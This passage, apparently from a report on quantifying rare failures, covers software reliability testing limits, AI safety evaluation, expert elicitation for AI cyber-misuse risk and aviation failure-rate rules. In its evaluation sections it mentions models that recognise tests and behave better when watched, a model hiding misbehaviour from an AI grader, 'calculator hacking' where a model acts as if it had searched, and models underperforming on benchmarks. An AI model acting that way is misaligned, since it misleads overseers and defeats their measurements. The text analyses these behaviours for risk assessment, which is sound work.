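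In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) extended this kind of trend to one failure in a billion hours, using data from six small programs that other researchers had debugged. They calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that rate would take 19 to 66 years, even for a slow system that processes one input a minute and with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use.

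### Why redundancy does not escape the limit

Combining several moderately reliable parts would require much less testing if the parts failed independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on every output, where each version has a failure probability p of one in a million per execution. If the versions fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of about 3p², or 3 in a trillion. At one execution per second, this is about 1 failure in 100 million hours. Testers could check each version's failure rate in a few million executions and use it to calculate the vote's failure rate.

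The calculation assumes that the versions are independent, and testing cannot establish that at such low rates. Without that assumption, the chance of a failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. Suppose that single versions fail once in 100,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that tests for 100 years has only about an 8 percent chance of seeing a joint failure, so it may conclude that the versions are independent. It would then claim about 3 failures in 10 billion hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

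To rule this out, the team has to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as establishing the same claim by testing the whole system. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore show that programs that fail fairly often don't fail independently, but no feasible experiment can confirm independence for programs that almost never fail.

The same limit applies to layers around an AI system. Testing the second layer only on attempts that got past the first saves effort only if the developer has an easier way to produce such attempts and they still resemble real ones. If a filter misses 1 percent of attempts and the monitor behind it stops 299 of those in a row, the joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. But it takes about 29,900 attempts to collect 299 that get past the filter, and testing both layers together on that many attempts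 without a failure would support the same claim.

### The argument twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that its basic message still held. Computers had become so much faster and cheaper that engineers could simulate very long tests. The doubt shifted to whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the software that judged the outputs could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a billion, compared with one in 10 million for Sizewell B's two decades earlier.

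The two authors also corrected a common misreading of their paper. Other writers had cited it as setting a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. The two authors had never proposed such a limit, and they thought it absurd to apply the same one to a few lines of code in a reactor and to an air traffic control network. The limit depends on the system, the evidence anyone can collect about it and the money available for testing.

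Readers drew opposite lessons from the 1993 paper. Some respected engineers thought that assigning probabilities to design faults wasted effort and encouraged self-deception, and they wanted better development practices without numbers. Others used the paper to defend existing aviation rules. They argued that if nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators were right to certify software without requiring proof of it.

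Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagreed about which practices make dangerous failures rare enough, and that this is itself a question about probability. They count it as a benefit if a probabilistic argument shows that nobody has grounds for much confidence in a system before it enters service. Their reply seems right to me, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what to do with a useful system whose reliability nobody can demonstrate.

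They would now put more weight on confidence and on what they call the probability of perfection, the chance that a program contains no relevant fault. Careful development and mathematical proof are evidence for perfection more than for any particular failure rate. But turning that evidence into a number would require knowing how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, and nobody was collecting those figures.

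### The conditions behind the numbers

The sample sizes above assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials represent real use. Daniels and Tudor, who lean towards the engineers who distrust such numbers, give examples where these assumptions fail. A program that cannot handle 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault and fail on 29 February 2020. A million copies that each run for one hour give a million hours of evidence, but none about the second hour. The same doubt applies to an AI agent that has passed a million short tasks and then gets one that lasts a week.

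They also insist that the count restart after any failure. That is too strict when the system is unchanged, as the table of trials with one or two failures shows, but it is a sensible default after someone has repaired the system.

For AI systems, common practice breaks three of the conditions.

**Tests drawn from real use.** Red-teamers deliberately attack a system to find inputs that make it fail, so their success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. Similarly, 299 failed attacks do not support a claim of 99 percent reliability against attackers in general, since all 299 may be variations on a few ideas.

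OpenAI has compared tests of this kind with real use (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took conversations that users had had with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, these simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI also tests models with prompts selected because they made earlier models misbehave, but it compared the two methods only on disallowed content, such as sexual material. There the simulated conversations were right 92 percent of the time and the selected prompts 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

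Models can also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of standard evaluations, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a very long run of tests without a failure is weak evidence about how it behaves outside testing.

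A failure rate measured in testing applies to the system as it was tested, but AI developers replace models every few months and adjust the models' instructions and filters in between. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. They can't tell how much of this variation came from changes in what users asked and how much from OpenAI's adjustments. Either way, a rate measured in the first month may be wrong by the third.

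**A reliable judge of failure.** Nobody can read a million transcripts, so developers use other AI models as graders. If a grader notices only half of all failures, 299 trials without a reported failure support an upper limit of 2 percent on the failure rate, rather than 1 percent. False alarms make the failure rate look higher than it is. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Among 10,000 answers, even if the grader catches the harmful one, about 10 of the 11 it flags will be harmless. When failures are this rare, the measured rate can be mostly grader error. People can check the flagged answers, but this won't reveal the failures that the grader missed, and a model that hides its misbehaviour well may deceive the grader every time.

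### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. A language model generates words by sampling at random from probabilities, and its developer can inspect those too. A prompt that got a safe answer may have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one, or a 1 in a billion chance. A tester who knows which can learn from prompts that never produced a failure.

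Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures at up to 1,000 times the scale of the test. They estimate the chance p of a harmful output for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The worst prompt's score often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it.

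Suppose, as a made-up example, that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). A straight line in the score means that the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who had sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failure.

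The forecasts were useful but rough. When the team used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the sizes and models they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method, which also had larger errors. Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

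Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Their method therefore extends the rule of three to larger numbers but still depends on the rule's main condition.

It also needs the chance of a harmful answer for each prompt, which takes many samples to measure when the chance is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If a particular harmful answer has a 1 in 10 chance in the unsafe version and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original, each appearance counts as 1/1,000. In 500 samples from the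 unsafe version, the tester would see about 50 such answers and estimate the rate as 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the tester would probably see none.

On small open models, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will never answer the same request harmfully. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

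Wording mattered even more than repetition. Another model, Phi-4, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request and a 19 percent chance of giving one to a paraphrase of it. A precise measurement for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the next user, who will phrase the request differently. Angell and colleagues predicted the risk of unseen prompts well by measuring many paraphrases, but they split the paraphrases at random, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already in the test, and entirely new requests would be a harder test. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

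Williams and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between forecasts and real deployment. They made 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three models, and the predicted rates were usually within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. They made the forecasts without knowing the outcome only for the last model, GPT-5.4. On average, those forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they were better in most categories where the rate changed substantially.

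The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for chat, but accurate simulation is harder for agents because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs that must also be imitated.

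Simulating real use is again limited by sample size. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures daily.

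## Estimating failure rates from expert judgement and risk models

Some harms can't be measured by running trials. For example, a developer can't let a criminal group attack a large company 299 times to see how often an AI model helps it succeed. Anyone estimating the probability of such harms has to ask experts. Asking them casually works badly, because they may interpret the question differently, follow the most senior person in the room, or give a single figure without saying how unsure they are. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures meant to reduce these problems. The US nuclear regulator uses it, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI.

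### How experts produce a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first divides the risk from one type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. It then breaks down the chance of success by the steps an attacker has to complete, much as a fault tree would.

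Dividing an attack into steps gives experts smaller questions that are easier to answer, and the answers show which step is hardest for the attacker. But a list of steps covers only the routes on the list, while an expert who judges directly whether a state could break into a network draws on everything they know about break-ins. Errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If an attack needs ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the attack works 35 percent of the time. Experts who put each step at 80 percent would get 11 percent. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps an attacker can skip, avoid counting the same obstacle twice, and stop dividing where good data exist for the outcome as a whole.

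Each expert then answers alone. For every quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. One expert might give a range of 5 to 30 percent, with a best guess of 12 percent, and be 80 percent sure of the range. The confidence figure is needed to compare ranges between experts, because another expert may be much closer to certain of theirs.

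Organisers can check how far to trust such ranges by asking calibration questions, to which they already know the answers. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for 20 known quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the ranges are far too narrow. Murray and colleagues use simple exercises of this kind as training. Roger Cooke's "classical model", another common method, also gives more weight to the experts who do best on the calibration questions.

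Next, the experts see one another's answers, discuss them and answer again individually. They discuss the answers to share evidence and check whether everyone understood the question in the same way, and they don't have to agree. This procedure is called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and is a variant of the older Delphi method.

The organisers then have to pool the answers, and the choice of average matters most when the risk is small. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1 in 1,000. The Reactor Safety Study used the geometric mean for its control rods. The ordinary average gives the correct chance of failure on the next attempt if each expert is equally likely to be right, but it depends mostly on the most pessimistic expert, so one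 careless answer can ruin it.

### Turning a benchmark into a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on a single step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems must develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25 percent without AI. The researchers wanted to know how much AI models of different capabilities would raise that figure.

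The researchers measured capability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the fastest human team's time. They chose five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts assumed it was the hardest exercise the AI model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success. The experts had 7.5 minutes to answer alone, 5 minutes to discuss and 2.5 minutes to revise.

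Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. The researchers later removed data from 2 who had misunderstood the question, which left 5 estimates for the hardest exercise.

For the easiest exercise, the revised answers all lay between 25.5 and 30 percent. One expert lowered their answer from 75 to 30 percent after the discussion. For the hardest exercise, the three remaining experts in one group said 70, 70 and 75 percent, while the two in the other group both said 38 percent. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such problems would help them greatly. The second group thought real malware development is messier than a self-contained exercise, and few criminals would know how to use the model well.

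The average of the five answers is about 58 percent, which nobody in either group gave. Because the experts had talked within their groups, their answers are closer to two opinions than to five. Adding more experts to the same two groups might not have helped much. Murray and colleagues think more hacking exercises wouldn't help either, since the experts disagree about what success on an exercise implies for a real attack. They recommend measuring that directly, for instance with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

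The participants also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Some had assumed different answers without saying so. Because the exercises came in order of difficulty, some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time.

### Passing ranges through a model

A decision usually depends on the whole risk, so analysts have to combine the estimates for each part. The best-known method for this in computer security is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It multiplies three factors, each given as a range: the number of attacks in a year (threat event frequency), the chance that an attack causes a loss (vulnerability), and the size of the loss (loss magnitude).

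Suppose that experts give these 90 percent ranges:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks per year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that an attack causes a loss | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

The middle values give an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Multiplying the low values gives $100 and multiplying the high ones gives $100 million, but all three factors are very unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value at random for each factor, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. If the factors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the results lie between about $1,900 and $5.4 million.

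The average result is about $1.9 million, 19 times the median, because a few very bad combinations contribute most of it. An operator who reports only the median hides most of the expected loss. The simulation also draws each factor independently, so if an expert who overestimates one factor tends to overestimate the others, the true range is wider than the simulated one. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert.

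A Bayesian network can represent dependence between the events themselves. It is a diagram in which each event has an arrow from whatever influences it, and a table giving its probability in every combination of those influences. Suppose that 20 percent of attackers are skilled, that a skilled attacker completes each of two steps half the time, and that an unskilled one completes each step 5 percent of the time. On average, an attacker completes either step with probability 14 percent, and multiplying the averages gives about 2 percent for both. The network keeps the two kinds of attacker apart:

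0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.052, or 5.2 percent.

The operator can also use events to update the network's estimates, which a list of average miss rates would not allow. If the operator sees that an attacker has completed the first step, the chance that this attacker is skilled rises from 20 to 71 percent, and the chance of completing the second step rises from 14 to 37 percent.

In a Bayesian network, an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows, which experts would have to fill in. The arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues point out in their account of a workshop with 22 experts that even ten ordinary parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated. Most current models of AI risk assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified,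 because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

### Broad and narrow estimates for AI

Researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI in two quite different ways. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes the first, which aims to cover as many kinds of harm as possible. Assessors take one capability, area of knowledge or means of acting at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system succeeding at the wrong thing as well as harm from its mistakes. They then trace how each harm could spread through society and use a workbook to combine the results into a report card.

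The assessors choose bands for likelihood and severity because there is no accident record from which to calculate exact values. The likelihood of a misuse scenario, for example, is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it does, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. If each of the three lies in a band that spans a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000. That range may be narrow enough to separate a trivial risk from an intolerable one, but it is too wide to show that a risk has fallen by half. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

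SaferAI, the research organisation that also ran the malware pilot, built nine detailed models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the models. A single model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so finding people for the rest would have been hard. The researchers therefore also had a language model play experts with different backgrounds.

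In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It rose further when the researchers assumed that AI could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks they used. Depending on the scenario, the increase came from more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a higher chance of success or greater damage.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100 percent. They also disagreed more when the AI was assumed to be more capable. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but often predicted a much smaller increase in the quantities, and so a lower total risk. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for the most capable AI. This looks more like overconfidence than better knowledge, because there is little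 evidence about such systems.

For now, the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the comparisons more useful, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most. Their methodology also leaves out some sources of risk. The ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so the models probably understate the total if rare attacks do enormous damage. All nine models also assume that the benchmark scores are right. If an AI model performed below its real ability, because the testers didn't try hard enough or it held back, every estimate would be too low.

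### What would count as validation

Developers of AI risk models cannot check them against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, because the catastrophes they model have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not settle which standard of validation would be both achievable and good enough. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so they are partly acknowledging a limitation of their own methods.

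An analyst can check a model against itself by changing an input and seeing how much the result moves, or by using estimates from different experts and seeing whether the same factors come out as most important. A model that fails these checks is fragile, but one that passes may still be wrong, since a consistent set of false assumptions would also pass.

Another option is to test a risk model one part at a time. An uplift study can measure how often novices complete a particular step with an AI model's help, and the researchers can compare the result with their experts' predictions. Murray and colleagues want to publish such predictions in advance. They also predict that if AI comes to solve every task in BountyBench, one of their two benchmarks, each criminal group of a certain type will carry out many more attacks in which it both steals and locks up a victim's data. Security companies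 should be able to see an increase that large, but it may be hard to tell what caused it, because AI and attackers' habits are changing together. As AI becomes part of ordinary attacks, there will also be fewer attacks without it for comparison.

Murray and colleagues tried a quicker check on an expert reviewing one of their models. They secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities he was to examine, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one expert and three false figures, and he might have missed a subtler error.

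It is also unclear what the totals represent. Murray and colleagues modelled nine of the 560 scenarios that can be formed by combining the kinds of attacker, target and method they considered. Several workshop participants therefore thought that such estimates are lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can still help a defender choose between two measures, but a developer who wants to show that a risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set such limits, starting with small networks for a few critical limits.

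The simulated experts were also controversial. They are cheap, and few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons. But their developers can mostly check them only against human experts, who disagree among themselves. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, particularly if future models can tell why they are being asked.

### Doubt about the estimate itself

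Without validation, some doubt remains about any estimate. The worst case of Bishop and colleagues, worked out earlier for a claim held with 95 percent confidence, has a general form. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y, which leaves a doubt of x. If the failure probability is y when the expert is right and 1 when the expert is wrong, the overall chance of failure on the next demand is

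(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 99 percent confident in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the doubt x is 0.01 and the claimed rate y is 0.0001. The bound is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099, or about 1 in 99. Claiming 1 in a billion with the same confidence barely changes the bound, to about 1 in 100. The doubt and the claimed rate play the same role in the formula, so the larger of the two dominates the result, and in practice that is usually the doubt.

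By the formula, treating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as the true value requires 99.91 percent confidence in the stronger claim of 1 in 10,000. A common argument assumes that less confidence is enough. During the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor, some people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 to be on the safe side and treat that as the true value.

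The bound applies to one demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against carrying it over to many. If each of 1,000 demands had an independent 1 in 99 chance of failure, at least one failure would be practically certain. But the expert is either right about the system or wrong about it, for all 1,000 demands. The worst case is therefore

1 − 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10.4 percent.

A little evidence also helps a great deal. If an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, the upper bound on its chance of failing on the next demand is about 1 in 95 before any testing, because the remaining 1 percent of doubt allows for a system that always fails. Fifty realistic demands without a failure rule that system out. The worst remaining case fails about 2 percent of the time, and the bound drops to about 1 in 1,750. However long the test, the bound never drops below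 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument about catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in claims such as the one that a particle accelerator has a negligible chance of destroying the Earth. If A means that the argument for such a claim is sound, the probability of the catastrophe X is

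P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a risk is 1 in a billion if the argument for that estimate is sound, and 1 in 10,000 if the argument has a serious flaw. If 1 in 1,000 such arguments has a serious flaw, the possibility of a flaw contributes 1 in 10 million to the total risk, which is 100 times the original estimate. Lowering the original estimate further would barely change the total.

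Bishop and colleagues' bound is the special case in which a flawed argument means certain failure. This is usually far too pessimistic, since a bridge can be safe even if the proof of its safety is wrong. But a realistic value for P(X | not A) has to come from evidence outside the argument, such as experience with similar systems, which is scarce for a new technology. Even careful work can rest on a flawed argument. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of the lithium in it would hardly react.

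### The Space Shuttle's record

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which we can compare expert estimates of a small probability with what happened. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the 1986 loss of Challenger, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and NASA's management gave the lower ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

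NASA flew 135 space shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is about one loss per 68 missions. If the risk of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39 percent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

How well pooling the two extremes would have worked depends on the type of average used. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, within a factor of about three of the actual record. The geometric mean is about 1 in 3,200, which is too low by a factor of nearly 50. One case can't settle which average is better, but it shows the danger of letting a low figure stated with great confidence pull down the result. The bound of Bishop and colleagues would also have helped, because even someone 99 percent confident in the managers' figure could have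 claimed a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 100.

Towards the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used their latest risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 successful flights before Challenger was only 8 percent. Those 24 flights could never have justified the managers' confidence, because they ruled out only risks above about 12 percent, at the usual 95 percent level.

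The reconstruction also deserves some caution, because NASA made it knowing about both accidents and about weaknesses that engineers discovered over three decades. Two losses are too few to confirm it, since they are consistent with an average risk of about 0.2 to 5 percent per flight.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical software, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that risk methods designed for hardware do not suit AI. An engineer can find a valve's failure rate by watching thousands of identical valves wear out, then combine it with the rates of other parts. An AI model has no parts that wear out, and its failures come from its design and training. Citing Khlaaf's paper, Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, and that how they reach their decisions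 is hard to follow.

Wisakanto and colleagues agree with much of this but want to keep probabilistic risk assessment. They compare modern AI to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation", and they don't think component failure rates can describe such a system. So they use broad bands and ask what a system could do, rather than which of its parts might break.

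The usual reply is that developers who refuse to give numbers still make the same judgements, but don't state them. If a developer would not release a model it thought had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, then by releasing a model it has judged the chance to be lower than that. If the developer writes down a figure and the reasons for it, others can find the step they disagree with, as the two groups in the malware pilot did. They can also check the figure later against what happened. A predicted tenfold increase in damage from cybercrime could clearly turn out to be wrong, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is compatible with almost any outcome.

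That is a good reason to write estimates down, but it doesn't make them accurate. A number can also give a guess more authority than it deserves, especially when a simulation reports it to two decimal places. Khlaaf's objection is most convincing against multiplying failure rates for parts of an AI system as if they were valves. It is less convincing against an expert's estimate of whether criminals with a given AI model would succeed, because that estimate doesn't require dividing the model into parts.

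She proposes first defining the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate, known as its operational design domain, and then assessing the hazards within them. The participants' questions in the malware pilot showed that experts need a similar definition before they can give a useful probability.

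## How aviation, nuclear power and process plants use failure rates

For decades, engineers in aviation, process plants and nuclear power have designed systems to meet failure rates that nobody could confirm by testing before the systems entered service. They combine these rates with design rules that apply regardless of the calculated probability, and with records of what goes wrong in operation.

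### Where one in a billion comes from

Early aircraft rules specified what designers had to build. One code required them to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam, as Vincent (2021) recalls in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*. This worked while aircraft systems were simple and mostly self-contained. With automatic landing in the early 1960s, and then Concorde, systems became so interconnected that regulators began to specify a level of safety and let designers show how they had met it.

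They took that level from the accident record. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the former Joint Aviation Authorities of Europe, sets out the reasoning:

1. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10 percent of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse, so all system faults together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours.
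4. An aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent it from flying on and landing safely, so each may occur at most once per billion hours.

The calculation is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight displays, regardless of which faults cause it.

The JAA calls the figure of 100 arbitrary, but it lets the engineers responsible for the brakes work to their own limit without waiting for the autopilot team. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a design met the total until someone had analysed every system together. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, all at the limit, its total risk is three times the target.

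The starting figure is uncertain too. Vincent puts the accident rate in the 1970s at roughly four per million hours, which makes the rate of accidents caused by systems four per 10 million hours. He says regulators set the target at one per 10 million hours to improve on that record, while the JAA says the aim was to keep the record from getting worse.

The number of catastrophes that a limit of one in a billion allows depends on the size of the fleet. Lloyd and Tye's 1982 book *Systematic Safety*, quoted in the mailing-list post *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, considers 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. If all 100 failure conditions are at the limit, one catastrophe might happen in about 30 years. In Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft, one condition at the limit has about a 10 percent chance of occurring in 30 years, so 100 such conditions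 would cause about ten catastrophes.

That doesn't fit well with the official wording. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, calls a failure condition "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. The wording and the number agree only for small fleets or for aircraft whose failure conditions mostly have probabilities well below the limit. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), says the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. The FAA has kept them since Concorde because the safety of aircraft in service has remained acceptable.

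### Severity classes

The guidance allows more frequent failures when the consequences are milder:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
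| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Failures with no effect on safety can occur any number of times, and manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor ones. A catastrophic failure must be a million times rarer than a minor one, whereas the severity weights that Rabanser and colleagues give to AI agents' violations differ by only a factor of four.

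The FAA doesn't apply these limits exactly. Because data on component failures are imprecise, it may accept a calculated three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. It may also reject a lower figure if experience shows the failure can happen. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the limit applies to each flight, so a manufacturer can't make the risk look smaller by averaging it over a long flight. Other writers are less careful about units. *Design for validation*, a paper on flight computers, applies one in a billion to a whole ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour.

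### Why no single failure may cause a catastrophe

US and European regulators do not normally accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail on any flight. The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. For example, if two hydraulic lines run side by side and a bursting tyre could cut both, they count as one line until the manufacturer separates or shields them.

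This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims independence. An AI developer who multiplies the miss rates of a filter and a monitor reverses that burden, because multiplying assumes the two fail independently unless someone shows otherwise.

The rule also lets engineers support most claims with evidence. No manufacturer can show from experience that a new valve fails only once in a billion hours, but airlines' records may show that each of two valves fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail within the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). Testing cannot confirm independence at such rates, but engineers can inspect an aircraft for shared causes of failure. They look in each zone for equipment that could damage its neighbours, consider outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and check for mistakes in design, manufacture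 or maintenance that could affect both valves.

The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply won't happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception. According to the JAA, even a long service record without the failure "can never be enough".

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, which leaves the aircraft one failure away from a catastrophe. Until 2024, US rules still allowed regulators to certify such designs, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). This final rule of 27 August, which took effect on 26 September, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of catastrophes from two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight.

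Suppose that a main system fails once in a million hours and its backup is out of action, unnoticed, one time in 1,000. The chance of losing both is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

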